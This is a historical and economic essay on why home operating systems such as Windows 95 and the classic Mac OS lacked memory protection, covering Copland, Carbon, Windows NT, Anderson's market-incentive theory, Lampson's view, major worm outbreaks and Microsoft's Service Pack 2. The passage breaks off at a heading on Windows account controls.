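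Suppose a word processor asks the Toolbox to redraw a window and passes it the address of the window's record. If the Toolbox is in a different address space, that address points to something else or to nothing. If every program has its own Toolbox, an extension that alters one copy has no effect on the others, and nothing keeps track of which program's window is in front. The Toolbox also could not handle a second call before finishing the first, so programs had to take turns.

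Apple's first serious attempt to solve this was Copland, which it began in 1994. Its new kernel could create protected address spaces, but Dierks explained in *Copland*, an article for Apple's developer journal, that Macintosh applications would still share one address space "for compatibility reasons." Code could run in a protected space only if it did not use the Toolbox, which meant it could use files and the network but not draw on the screen or interact with the user. Apple planned to run its own file-sharing server in a protected space.

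Apple's *Kernel and OS Services* (1995), a confidential draft for developers, shows the same division. The shared space contains the old system variables and system memory, which Apple kept only for compatibility, and any process outside it can have its own address space. A spreadsheet and a word processor both need windows, so their main parts would have stayed in the shared space, where the spreadsheet could still have ruined a letter open in the word processor. Tech Monitor observed that even programs designed for Copland would tend to be hybrids, with the parts that used the Toolbox left unprotected. Users would have gained a sturdier file system and kernel, but to have all their programs protected, they would have had to wait for Copland's successor, Gershwin, which BYTE (1994) listed for 1996.

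Neither system reached the public. Copland was due in late 1995, then in mid-1996. Managers kept adding features, and different teams worked on pieces that did not fit together. Developers who tried it in 1996 could open documents but not edit text, and it crashed repeatedly. Apple canceled it that August. Compatibility had made the design more complicated and less useful, but bad management seems to have contributed more to its failure. Copland is therefore weaker evidence for the compatibility explanation than it first appears. A better-run project might have delivered what Apple had promised, although even then ordinary Macintosh programs would not have been isolated from each other.

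### Rhapsody, Carbon and Classic

At the end of 1996 Apple agreed to buy NeXT, which had a working operating system that isolated programs from each other. Apple planned to turn that system into a new one for the Macintosh, called Rhapsody. Old programs would run in the Blue Box, a single process containing a copy of the old Mac OS. They could still crash each other there, but Microprocessor Report pointed out that the user would then have to restart only the Blue Box.

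Developers had to rewrite a program for NeXT's programming interface to give it protection of its own. They disliked the idea, and The Register (2011) reported that Adobe and other major companies rebelled against learning an entirely new interface. The Macintosh enthusiast Every estimated, as Tech Monitor reported, that converting a program would have taken a year. A company would also have had to maintain two versions, because its existing customers were still using the old system. Rhapsody had practically no users or applications, while Mac OS had 22 million users and more than 12,000 applications according to TidBITS's *Jobs Outlines Mac OS Strategy at WWDC*.

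Apple gave way in May 1998 with an interface called Carbon. It had gone through the more than 8,000 functions that Macintosh programs could call and found that a protected system could support about 6,000 of them. Carbon combined these with some new functions. Apple also examined 100 existing applications and found that, on average, 90% of their calls were to functions it could keep. Once developers replaced the other 10%, their programs could run in protected memory. Tech Monitor gave different totals, 4,000 functions kept and 2,000 dropped, but it also put the work at about a tenth of each program.

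Carbon ended the programming practices that isolation could not accommodate. For example, a Carbon program no longer read the record describing a window. It called a function to get the window's title or size, so the system could store the record anywhere. A few Adobe engineers, with some help from Apple, got a preliminary version of Photoshop running on Carbon in little more than a week, but Adobe did not sell a version for Mac OS X until 2002. Programs also varied widely around the average of 90%. TidBITS warned that utilities and extensions might depend much more on the functions Apple had dropped.

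Apple also planned to make Carbon available for the existing Mac OS. Publishers could convert a program once and sell it to people on either system, so they did not have to wait for Mac OS X to attract users.

Apple kept the Blue Box idea for unconverted programs and renamed it Classic. TidBITS's *Mac OS X or Mac OS NeXT?* describes Classic as a virtual machine for the old Mac OS, in which programs would not gain the new system's advanced features. In January 2000, Apple (2000) announced that Mac OS X could run most of the more than 13,000 existing applications without changes, and that over 100 developers had promised to support it. If the spreadsheet and the word processor both used Carbon, each had its own memory. If only one did, the other ran in Classic and could not alter the Carbon program's memory. If both ran in Classic, a bug in the spreadsheet could still ruin the letter in the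 word processor.

Apple hoped to ship Mac OS X in the autumn of 1999 but did not release it until March 2001. For about seventeen of the roughly forty-eight months after the NeXT deal, it had worked on a plan that the largest publishers would not accept.

### What was impossible and what cost too much

An obvious objection to the compatibility explanation is that Windows NT isolated processes and still ran old programs in 1993, eight years before Windows XP. If Microsoft could do this for office computers, old software can't have made it impossible on home computers.

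For most programs that is correct. Microsoft considered having Windows 95 run each 16-bit program in its own virtual machine, as IBM's later versions of OS/2 did, but decided against it. According to Microsoft's guide for reviewers, every such program would have needed separate copies of the main parts of Windows, which would have taken up to 2 MB each. Microsoft called the extra memory a "memory tax" and rejected NT's method for the same reason, since Windows 95 had to run on machines with 4 MB.

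Running three old programs in separate protected processes would have taken up to 6 MB of extra memory. That was more than a 4 MB machine had in total, about 35% of the memory in an average new desktop of 1996, and 11% in one of 1998. Putting all the old programs in a single protected process, as NT did by default, would have taken less, but even one extra copy of 2 MB would have filled half of a 4 MB machine. So in 1995 compatibility and hardware cost were largely the same obstacle. Isolating new programs took little extra memory, as did running old programs without isolation, but protecting the system from old programs took memory that many home computers did not have.

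In some cases, no system could realistically provide both compatibility and protection. An 80286 could not run ordinary DOS programs at full speed in protected mode, because they used segment numbers in a way that mode did not allow. No system could give a game direct control of the hardware and also guarantee that the game would not crash the machine. Nor could a system isolate two programs from each other if they depended on altering each other's memory. At best, it could run them together in a shared environment isolated from other programs, as NTVDM and Classic did.

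The first of these limits mattered most before 1990, when few PCs had an 80386. From 1990 to about 1996, Microsoft could have protected the system from most old programs, but only with more memory than a typical home computer had. After that, home computers had enough memory, and the remaining obstacles were mainly DOS games and old drivers. Losing these would have hurt the people who used them, but that is a weak reason for five more years without isolation, especially as Microsoft could have kept selling Windows 95 to anyone who needed it.

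Compatibility explains Apple's last five years better. Apple owned a system with full isolation from early 1997, and by then its customers could increasingly afford the memory. The Blue Box would have run most of their old programs, but the programs people used every day would have gained nothing from the new system until their publishers adapted them. Apple could only reduce that work, from a complete rewrite to changing about a tenth of each program's calls, and then persuade companies such as Adobe and Microsoft that the result would sell.

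## The explanation from market incentives

Adobe could force Apple to abandon Rhapsody because people buy an operating system for the programs that run on it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made this dependence on programs central to his economic explanation of insecure software. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) attributes insecurity to bad incentives at least as much as to technical failings. The people who could protect a system often don't bear the losses when it fails.

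### Why operating system vendors court developers

Anderson begins with the network effect and adds two other features of software markets. The first copy of a program may cost millions of dollars to produce and later copies almost nothing, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per copy. Switching is also expensive for customers who have bought programs for one system and learned to use it. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, which makes an early lead extremely valuable. Anderson therefore considered it rational for Microsoft to ship products early and get them right by version 3, a habit that critics mocked.

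Operating system vendors compete largely for developers. In his 1999 findings in the antitrust case against Microsoft, published online as the Justice Department's *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson explained that a new system could attract plenty of users if enough publishers supported it, but that each publisher waits for the others to take the risk.

Security rules add work for developers, which can deter them from supporting a new system. Suppose a publisher expects to sell 10,000 copies of a program on a new system and earn $40 on each, or $400,000. Adapting the program costs $350,000, so it is worth doing. If the system's security rules add $100,000 of work, the publisher would lose $50,000 and so wouldn't adapt it. With one program fewer, the system is less attractive to buyers and to the next publisher. On an established system with five times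 as many users, the same publisher would earn $2 million and accept the rules.

A vendor therefore gains most from leaving security out while it is still competing for market position. Anderson's *Economics* (2020), a chapter of his textbook, argues that a rational vendor lets every application run with full authority until it has won the market, and may add security afterwards. Anderson saw the same sequence in IBM's mainframe systems, telephone exchanges and the early Symbian software for mobile phones.

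In 2001 Anderson applied the argument to both lines of Windows. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, which are rules about who may read or change each file, but most applications either ran with an administrator's authority or needed the user to turn on dangerously powerful services. Even if NT checked every request from these applications, it might refuse almost none. Anderson's explanation was that mandatory security "would subtract value" by making developers' lives harder.

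The explanation from market incentives is more convincing for privilege separation than for memory protection. A developer whose program loses some of its authority has extra work to do and gets little in return. Memory protection helps developers find their own bugs, which is why Intel recommended it, and it keeps another company's bug from crashing their program. But developers could use it to find their own bugs even if their customers had no protection. Panettieri's *Which Windows?*, a 1996 guide for readers of WINDOWS Magazine, pointed out that programmers could safely debug software on NT. They could then sell it to people who used Windows 95.

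### Security that buyers cannot judge

Anderson also borrowed the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers won't pay the full price of a good car, and owners of good cars stop offering them.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for an insecure operating system and $140 for a secure one, and security adds $30 to the cost of each copy. If buyers could tell the two apart, vendors would make the secure system, since it is worth $40 more and costs only $30 more. But if buyers can't tell, and believe that half the systems on sale are secure, they will pay $120 for either. The vendor of the secure system gets the same price as its rival but spends $30 more per copy, so it stops adding security. Once buyers realize that every system is insecure, the price falls to $100.

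Even a buyer who can judge security may not want to pay for all of it, because some of the harm from an insecure computer falls on other people. Economists call this an externality. Suppose an attacker takes over a home computer and uses it to flood a shop's website with traffic. The owner loses $10 through a slower machine and the shop loses $200. Protection costing $50 would prevent $210 of harm but would save the owner only $10. The economist Hal Varian thought people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves yet refuse to spend $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon. *Information Security Economics* reports that in 2000 Camp and Wolfram compared an insecure computer to a coal fire and proposed a market in vulnerability credits like the market in carbon credits.

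Crashes are different because most of the loss falls on the computer's user. But they still create an externality between publishers. When a bug in a spreadsheet program ruins a letter and the user blames the word processor, the spreadsheet's publisher avoids some of the consequences of its mistake. Memory protection would have shifted more of those consequences to the publisher at fault, so careful publishers had a reason to want it, while careless ones benefited from its absence.

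### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

Anderson's best evidence that incentives affect security comes from banks. In *Judd v Citibank*, Dorothy Judd denied making cash-machine withdrawals that the bank had charged to her account. The judge ruled that Citibank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove that. US regulators then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud.

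When customers disputed withdrawals, British banks told them they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a dishonest friend or relative. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) describes a policeman who found six withdrawals, totaling £460, that he did not remember making. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. It emerged at the trial that the bank had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions, but the court still convicted him.

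False claims cost the average bank in the United States about $15,000 a year, though British bankers predicted that a refund rule like the American one would bring an avalanche of them. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) reports that a British minister said in June 1992 that errors affected at most two of the three million transactions made each day. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, someone who made one withdrawal a week for 50 years, or 2,600 in all, would have about a one in four chance of running into an error.

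American banks bore the losses from fraud, yet they spent less on security than British banks and suffered less fraud. British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software and put cameras on cash machines in high-risk areas. Anderson concluded that the British hardware was mainly meant to help banks win disputes with customers. British banks' refusal to believe complaints also protected dishonest employees, who knew that nobody was likely to investigate.

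The comparison has weaknesses. Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks, and banking in the two countries differed in other ways. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* (2012) that the spending figures had puzzled him until Varian suggested in 2000 that legal protection had made British banks careless. The explanation therefore came after the evidence, and this comparison is not an independent test of it. Still, it is hard to see why banks would look for faults in their own systems if customers paid for the resulting losses.

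### Software licenses

Software vendors were in a similar position to the British banks. A typical mass-market license of the 1990s gave a short warranty that the program would work roughly as its manual described, and offered a replacement or refund if it did not. The vendor disclaimed responsibility for lost data, lost profits and other consequences, and often limited any remaining liability to the price of the software.

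Vendors of business software had other ways to avoid blame. Anderson described in 1994 how they offered to install upgrades for a substantial fee. Most customers installed the upgrades themselves to save money, and so lost much of their ability to sue if an upgrade corrupted their files. Firms that wrote custom software had clients sign off on every small change to the specification, partly to avoid blame.

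Even without these terms, few home users could have won a case over a crash. They would often have blamed the wrong program, and restarting the machine erased the evidence, so they would have faced the same impossible burden of proof as Judd.

Liability would have given Microsoft and Apple a reason to isolate programs sooner, though it might also have led them to ban risky programs or raise prices. But unlike Judd, who could not choose how her bank's computers worked, PC buyers tired of crashes could, in principle, buy a more stable system.

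### Buyers knew about the crashes

Users could see for themselves when their computers froze, and Microsoft told them that a more robust system existed. Microsoft's *Windows 95 and Windows NT Workstation Product Comparison* (1996) has a row for whether the system is "completely protected" from misbehaving Windows programs, with "No" for Windows 95 and "Yes" for NT. Panettieri told readers plainly that NT rarely crashed.

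The market for lemons therefore explains weak security much better than it explains missing memory protection. Buyers could find out how often NT crashed by asking a colleague, but to judge how well it resisted an intruder, they had to rely on something like its C2 rating from the US government, which applied only to a computer that was not on a network.

Buyers may have placed a low value on stability. By late 1998 Microsoft was urging companies to move to NT, and its *The Business Case for Windows NT Workstation 4.0 Today* (1998) put a dollar value on each of NT's advantages. Citing a study that found NT three times as reliable as Windows 95 or 98, Microsoft valued the difference at $13 to $73 per user per year, depending on the job. It valued NT's speed advantage, by then 22 to 30% over the other two systems, at $246 to $2,133.

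Those figures assume that the average Windows 95 or 98 user restarted the computer once a day. At the $20.20 an hour that Microsoft assumed for a manager's pay, $73 is about three and a half hours a year. The estimate counts only the time spent restarting, not lost work, so it is probably too low. It was also an estimate for offices. But Microsoft was trying to sell NT, and it still valued reliability less than any other benefit it priced.

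In its 1996 comparison, Microsoft recommended NT to businesses for which a crash was expensive, such as those that processed transactions or had customers waiting on the telephone. A household that lost twenty minutes of a game in a crash had less reason to pay for NT.

### Why OS/2 lost

OS/2 offered protected memory from 1987, and IBM had the money to promote it. Judge Jackson blamed OS/2's failure on its shortage of applications. IBM introduced OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers and copy parts of Windows' programming interface. At its peak, OS/2 had 10% of the market for PC operating systems and about 2,500 applications, while Windows had more than 70,000. IBM stopped trying to attract developers in 1996. IBM's own PC division had little choice but to sell Windows. IBM calculated in 1995 that the division would lose 70 to 90% of its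 sales volume if it did not offer Windows 95.

Critics disputed parts of this account. The Cato Institute counted no more than 1,300 distinct Windows desktop applications on sale at Amazon, excluding games and educational programs. The count omits anything Amazon did not sell, including many specialized business programs, but it suggests that the gap was smaller than Jackson's totals imply. Most people don't need thousands of programs, only the few they already use and some assurance that they will be able to buy the next one they need.

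eWeek argued that Jackson had given IBM too much credit, because for two years IBM sold a version of OS/2 that handled DOS programs much worse than Windows did. People mostly owned DOS programs, so a buyer who cared about crashes could reasonably have preferred Windows.

Microsoft's contracts were another obstacle. From 1988 to July 1994, according to the Justice Department, Microsoft persuaded many PC manufacturers to pay it a royalty on every computer they sold with a particular processor, whether or not the computer came with Microsoft's software. If Microsoft and IBM each charged $50 a copy, a manufacturer that replaced Microsoft's system with OS/2 on one of these computers would have paid $100 instead of $50. This mattered a great deal because most people took the system that came with the machine. In its 1994 complaint, the Justice Department noted that about 80% of the copies of Windows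 that Microsoft sold in the first half of that year went through manufacturers.

The contracts can't be the whole explanation, since OS/2 Warp went on sale after they had ended and still failed. By then Windows had the applications, partly because of IBM's earlier mistakes. Network effects better explain why OS/2 could not recover than why it fell behind.

### Why NT stayed in the office

Network effects are a weaker explanation for NT's slow adoption, because Microsoft owned both NT and Windows 95. Jackson found that no applications barrier kept people from moving to a new version of Windows, because Microsoft made sure each version ran the old programs. NT was less compatible with old programs than Windows 95 was, but it did not have to start from nothing as OS/2 did.

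NT's trouble with games and old devices mattered most at home. NT came with about 3,000 device drivers, compared with 4,000 for Windows 95, and some of Hewlett-Packard's consumer printers did not work with it. Game developers had little interest in supporting it. Panettieri advised people upgrading a home PC to stay with Windows 95 for at least another year. In 1996, Windows 95 had more than 50 million users, about five times as many as OS/2. Microsoft insiders put NT's installed base at 2.5 million.

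NT also cost more. Microsoft (1996) priced NT Workstation 4.0 at about $319, with no discount for people moving from Windows 95. Upgrading from Windows 3.1 to Windows 95 cost at most $109. On a new computer, NT added about $90 to the price. A light user who valued stability at $13 a year would take almost seven years to recover that $90. At $73 a year, it would take fifteen months.

Microsoft may have wanted to keep Windows 95 and NT distinct. Anderson's 2001 paper quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling in them. Anderson noted that software companies often disable features in their cheaper products for a similar reason. He did not accuse Microsoft of doing this with memory protection, but a fully protected Windows 95 would have given companies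 less reason to pay for NT.

There is little evidence for this. Windows 95 was not a copy of NT with protection turned off, and there were technical reasons for its open memory. By the end of 1998, Microsoft was also telling companies that the major manufacturers would install NT on new PCs at no extra charge, which is hard to reconcile with protecting a premium price.

Microsoft did use its position to prepare for the change. A publisher that wanted the "Designed for Windows 95" logo on its box had to make the program run on NT as well. Some critics thought Microsoft was strong-arming developers. The requirement is what Anderson's later account predicts of a vendor that has won the race for its market, and it weakens the claim that Microsoft could not risk asking more of developers in the mid-1990s.

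A dominant vendor may also have to keep investing in security to hold its market share. In the model in *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016), the leader faces this pressure because attackers prefer the larger platform, where their malware spreads further. Ordinary crashes put no such pressure on Microsoft, because accidental bugs are not aimed at the most popular system.

In 1996 people in the industry already expected the Windows 95 line to move to NT's kernel eventually. Until that happened, no household could buy a system that protected programs from one another and also ran nearly all of the household's games and devices. Microsoft was the only company in a position to sell one, and it risked losing few customers by taking another five years, because IBM had given up on the home market and the Macintosh crashed too.

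## The explanation from visible disasters

A user whose computer crashed usually lost a few minutes and perhaps a page of work. Butler Lampson, who had helped design Berkeley's time-sharing machine in the 1960s and later worked for Microsoft, thought small losses explained why almost every computer system in service was still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of research. He argued in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) that security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to run, so people learn from experience how little of it they can get away with. Because there had been little damage, they decided they didn't need much.

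Lampson compared the cost of protection with the risk of loss, which is the cost of recovery multiplied by the probability of a loss. Suppose a virus would cost a household $200 in time and repairs, and the chance of catching one is 5% a year. The risk is $10 a year. If protection costs $30 and stops a favorite game from working, the household is better off without it.

Experience also teaches people to err toward granting too much access. People complain at once when a setting gives them too little access to do their work, but nobody notices excess access until an audit or an attack.

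Lampson relied mainly on what people bought. Customers complained about poor security but would not spend much money, give up many features or accept much inconvenience to improve it. Only firewalls and antivirus programs had really succeeded, and their makers had designed them to need no setup. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because buyers who can't judge security or don't bear the losses would refuse to pay for it even if the damage were great.

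Lampson predicted that serious damage would change buyers' priorities and make systems more secure, but only slowly unless there was a catastrophe.

### Eight outbreaks and their costs

A virus needs a person to run an infected program or open an attachment, while a worm spreads over a network by itself. The first worm to spread widely, named after its author, Robert Morris, appeared on the Internet on November 2, 1988. It clogged computers at most major American research centers, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

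For later outbreaks, the best-known loss estimates came from two consulting firms, Computer Economics and Mi2g. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for Congress, compared the two firms' figures. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured the spread of those two worms directly. For Blaster, the highest count is in Government Executive's *Blindsided* (2004), and the loss estimate comes from a U.S. House hearing.

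| Outbreak | Date | Spread | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | November 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | $100,000 to $10 million |
| CIH | Appeared in 1998, destroyed data on April 26, 1999 | Hundreds of thousands of PCs, according to press reports | Not in the two firms' list |
| Melissa | March 1999 | Mailed itself to 50 addresses from each infected computer | $1.1 billion |
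| ILOVEYOU | May 2000 | Perhaps one or two million computers | $8.75 billion |
| Code Red | July 2001 | 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours | $2.6 to $2.75 billion |
| Nimda | September 2001 | Spread through e-mail, web servers and shared folders | $0.7 to $1.5 billion |
| Slammer | January 2003 | At least 75,000 computers, most within 10 minutes | $1.05 to $1.25 billion |
| Blaster | August 2003 | From about 100,000 computers to 8 million | At least $525 million |

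Even the counts of infected computers are uncertain. The figure of 6,000 for the Morris worm reportedly began as an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated 1,000 to 3,000. For Blaster, sensors watching unused Internet addresses detected about 106,000 infected machines in a day, while Microsoft's removal tool cleaned 8 million.

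The dollar figures are less reliable. Mi2g put the cost of SoBig, an e-mail worm of 2003, at $30.91 billion, 28 times Computer Economics' estimate of $1.10 billion. Both firms sold security services, and outsiders could not examine their models. Their estimates for ILOVEYOU were identical, but nobody can tell whether the firms reached them independently. The estimated losses come to about $7,200 per infected machine for Code Red, which a restart removed from memory, and $66 for Blaster. Some of Code Red's cost fell on people whose computers it never infected, but the gap is still hard to believe.

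Some of the estimates may have been too low, because companies had reasons to hide attacks. Many also couldn't measure the damage. In a 2003 survey of American organizations, 75% reported financial losses from computer crime but only 47% could quantify them. Cashell and colleagues also reviewed studies in which companies' share prices fell by 1 to 5% after news of an attack, although those studies covered only a few days. In 2020, NIST, the US standards agency, noted that many people still questioned the validity of estimates of cybercrime losses.

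Whether there had been "little damage" therefore depends on whose estimate one believes. Lampson put the number of people on the Internet at half a billion, so the consultants' lowest estimate for 2003, $13 billion for viruses and worms, comes to $26 per person. Their highest, $226 billion for a wider range of attacks, comes to $452. The lower figure fits the way people behaved. Mi2g also put the damage for February 2004 alone at $83 billion, which is within the $52 to $103 billion that Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated for a worst-case worm. Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, doubted that even such a worm would add much to the cost of owning Windows, because some people already rebuilt their systems a few times a year.

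### Which attacks memory protection could stop

CIH exploited the kind of gap that Schulman had found in Windows 95. The processor uses a table of kernel routines to run when particular events occur, and Windows 95 let ordinary programs write to that table. CIH replaced one address in the table with that of its own code and then triggered the event, so the processor ran the virus in privileged mode. On the chosen date, the virus overwrote the start of the hard disk and, on some machines, the chip that held the start-up program. The virus did not work on Windows NT, where only the kernel could write to the table.

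Windows Me, Microsoft's next home system after CIH, came out in 2000 and still belonged to the unprotected line. This is evidence against the idea that visible damage could bring memory protection to homes sooner, since CIH should have had that effect. The evidence is not decisive, because Microsoft had little more than a year to react. People also had a cheaper remedy than a new operating system, since antivirus programs could detect CIH.

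Memory protection would have done little against the other seven. The Morris worm infected Unix machines that already isolated processes, getting in through flaws in utility programs, guessed passwords, and settings that let one computer trust another. GAO's *Information Security* explains that ILOVEYOU arrived as an e-mail attachment, usually from someone the recipient knew, and that opening it sent copies to everyone in the recipient's address book. Any program the user ran was allowed to do this.

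Blaster attacked all current versions of Windows except Windows Me, according to eWeek's *Blaster Worm on the Move*. Moving to XP gave a household process isolation, which Windows Me lacked, but it also added a service that listened for requests from other computers on port 135, one of the numbered channels for network traffic.

Suppose someone is writing a letter on such a machine when Blaster connects to port 135. The worm sends a message longer than the space the service has reserved for it. The excess overwrites neighboring data, including the address of the instructions the service should run next, so the service starts running instructions from the message. The page tables don't prevent this because every byte the worm has overwritten belongs to the service. The worm can't write directly into the word processor's memory, but the service runs with the system's authority, so the worm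 can open a command line for the attacking computer, download the rest of its code, and read, change or delete the saved letter.

### The Gates memo

On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on Trustworthy Computing, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted in full. He told them to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. He mentioned the previous year's viruses and the September 11 attacks, and warned that a flaw in one product now affected customers' opinion of the whole company. He also touched on crashes, in a remark about people who would not install a new program because it might destabilize their computers.

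Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* credits Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU with prompting the memo. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining security flaws to Gates and giving him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. A few days after Gates finished the book, a senior colleague, Craig Mundie, presented the plan that became Trustworthy Computing. The worms may have made Gates receptive, but he also had a proposal ready to adopt.

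He also had a commercial motive. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a set of products for building Internet services, and he wrote in the memo that people would not use them unless they trusted the company. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) describes the initiative as Microsoft's third on security in a year. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), complained that Microsoft had always patched individual programs without reconsidering the design that left them open to attack. He was surprised that the company was only now listening to its customers.

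The memo committed Microsoft to substantial work, including an intensive security review of Windows. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, a slide based on a New York Times report, 7,000 programmers were to stop development for February 2002 and train in security. That is nearly 600 person-years of work.

But better code in future products did not protect the copies people already had. Slammer struck a year after the memo, and Blaster nineteen months after it. Microsoft had released patches for the flaws 23 days before Code Red's main outbreak, about six months before Slammer and 26 days before Blaster, but many owners had not installed them.

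### What Service Pack 2 changed

Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft left it off by default. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned it on. The update made several other changes:

- It installed later updates silently for consumers, and added a Security Center to show whether the main protections were on.
- It let administrators make the service that Blaster had attacked refuse anonymous callers.
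- It could mark memory pages as data, so that a suitable processor would refuse to run instructions from them.
- It replaced parts of Windows with versions recompiled to resist overlong messages like Blaster's.

With the firewall on, Blaster's first attempt to connect to port 135 gets no answer, so the worm never reaches the faulty service. Microsoft noted that the firewall blocked only unsolicited incoming traffic and did not stop programs on the computer from making outgoing connections. It therefore did not protect a user who opened a malicious attachment.

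The protection for data pages repeated part of the earlier history. In 2004 few home computers had a processor that supported it, and Redmond Channel Partner's *XP SP2* (2004) explained how to turn it off for old programs that did not work with it.

Microsoft had previously left such choices to users. Its *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* admits that people often ignored security features for fear that "something might break." That fear was reasonable, since InternetNews' *Microsoft: Windows XP SP2 Will be Disruptive* reported Microsoft's warning that the update would cause major disruption unless developers adjusted their programs. In 1995 Microsoft had left memory unprotected partly to keep old software running, but with this update it knowingly broke some programs to protect people from worms.

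In June 2004, two months before Microsoft released Service Pack 2, Lampson wrote that the company was sacrificing some compatibility and convenience for security, but that the changes had "not been dramatic." Service Pack 2 was not a dramatic technical change either. Its most important step was to switch on a firewall that people already had, but its effect was larger than that of a minor technical change. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a Microsoft manager reported an immediate benefit from the improved firewall and said the vast majority of the update's users had turned on automatic updates. A security engineer who had tracked Blaster said it survived mostly on home computers whose owners had never installed the patch.

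### The order of events

The worms came too late to explain why consumer computers adopted memory protection. Microsoft began work on NT in 1988 and sold it from 1993. Apple released Mac OS X in March 2001, four months before Code Red. Microsoft had finished XP before Nimda appeared, and began selling it in October 2001. In his memo, Gates refers to XP as a product already in use.

There is also little evidence that worms sped up the move to protected systems. Windows XP already had more than a third of the market in the spring of 2003, before the Blaster worm appeared. Blaster mostly attacked newer systems, so it gave owners of older home systems no reason to switch.

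Visible disasters do help explain changes to default settings. The Windows XP firewall had been available for almost three years, and Microsoft turned it on by default only after Slammer and Blaster had shown that optional patches left many computers open to attack. The worms explain this timing better than Anderson's theory that vendors add security once they have won their market, because Microsoft already dominated the market when it shipped XP with the firewall off. The theory does help explain why Microsoft could impose the change on developers. The worms also explain part of the later effort to limit programs' authority, including the account changes in Windows Vista.

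### Why some outbreaks changed software and others did not

The speed of an outbreak affected what kind of defense seemed adequate. The Morris worm appeared on a Wednesday night, university experts had posted repairs by late Thursday, and most sites were free of it by Friday evening. After that success, setting up emergency teams was a natural response. The Slammer worm spread too fast for such teams to stop it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. If growth had never slowed, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's rate and in ten hours at Code Red's. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine long before then, so only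 a defense that was already running could have helped.

Who suffered also mattered, because large customers could put far more pressure on Microsoft than households could. The Morris worm took up researchers' time but did no permanent damage. NASA's Ames Research Center put its losses at $72,500. Code Red mostly infected the computers of home users and small businesses, although large corporations got most of the attention. Slammer disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data terminals of an emergency call center near Seattle. In August 2003 Welchia, a worm that used the same flaw as Blaster, infected 100,000 of the 400,000 computers on the US Navy and Marine Corps network.

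Pressure works best on a company that can fix the problem. When the Morris worm spread in 1988, nobody was in charge of the Internet, and several firms sold their own versions of Unix. One vendor told GAO that it had to distribute about twelve different patches for a single flaw. More than a month after the worm, several vendors reportedly still had not supplied repairs. By contrast, Microsoft had written the web server that Code Red attacked, the database that Slammer attacked and the Windows service that Blaster attacked. Customers knew whom to blame, and Microsoft could change the defaults for everyone who installed one update.

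The ILOVEYOU outbreak also led to a change, though it spread more slowly than Slammer. Microsoft could have blamed users, who had to open an attachment for it to spread, but eventually changed its Outlook e-mail program to block such attachments. Gates cited this as a good example in his memo, while The Register complained that it had taken years of public humiliation.

Ordinary crashes put much less pressure on anyone than the worms did. They may have wasted more time in total, but they happened to one person at a time, and Windows 95 never froze on millions of computers at once for a reason everyone knew.

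## Administrator accounts and Windows permission prompts

Windows XP kept programs out of each other's memory, but on most home computers it also let every program act as an administrator. Suppose someone in 2003 downloads a free game that contains malicious code. Without touching any other program's memory, the game can delete the user's saved letters, switch off the firewall, replace parts of Windows and set itself to run whenever the computer starts. The kernel allows all of this because the person who started the game is an administrator.

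### Why home users ran as administrators

Windows NT had always offered standard accounts, whose users can run programs but can't change the system, and companies commonly gave them to employees. Households rarely used them. Fathi's *User Account Control*, a 2008 post about the development of Windows 7, reported that 75% of machines other than servers had a single account with full administrator rights. Every computer needs an administrator, so Windows gave those rights to the first account, and most owners never created another. People also expected to control their own computers.

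Developers came to depend on administrator rights, often without noticing. Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* identifies the most common mistake as saving settings or user data in places meant for the system. Administrators can write there, so these programs worked for their developers and most home customers but could fail on a standard account. Windows had similar faults. XP required administrator rights even to view the time zone in the clock's control panel, because it did not distinguish the time zone, which affects only how the computer displays the time, from the clock.

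If a family had switched to standard accounts, some of its programs would therefore have stopped working. Developers had little reason to fix those programs while so few home customers used standard accounts.

### Two tokens, a separate desktop and redirected files

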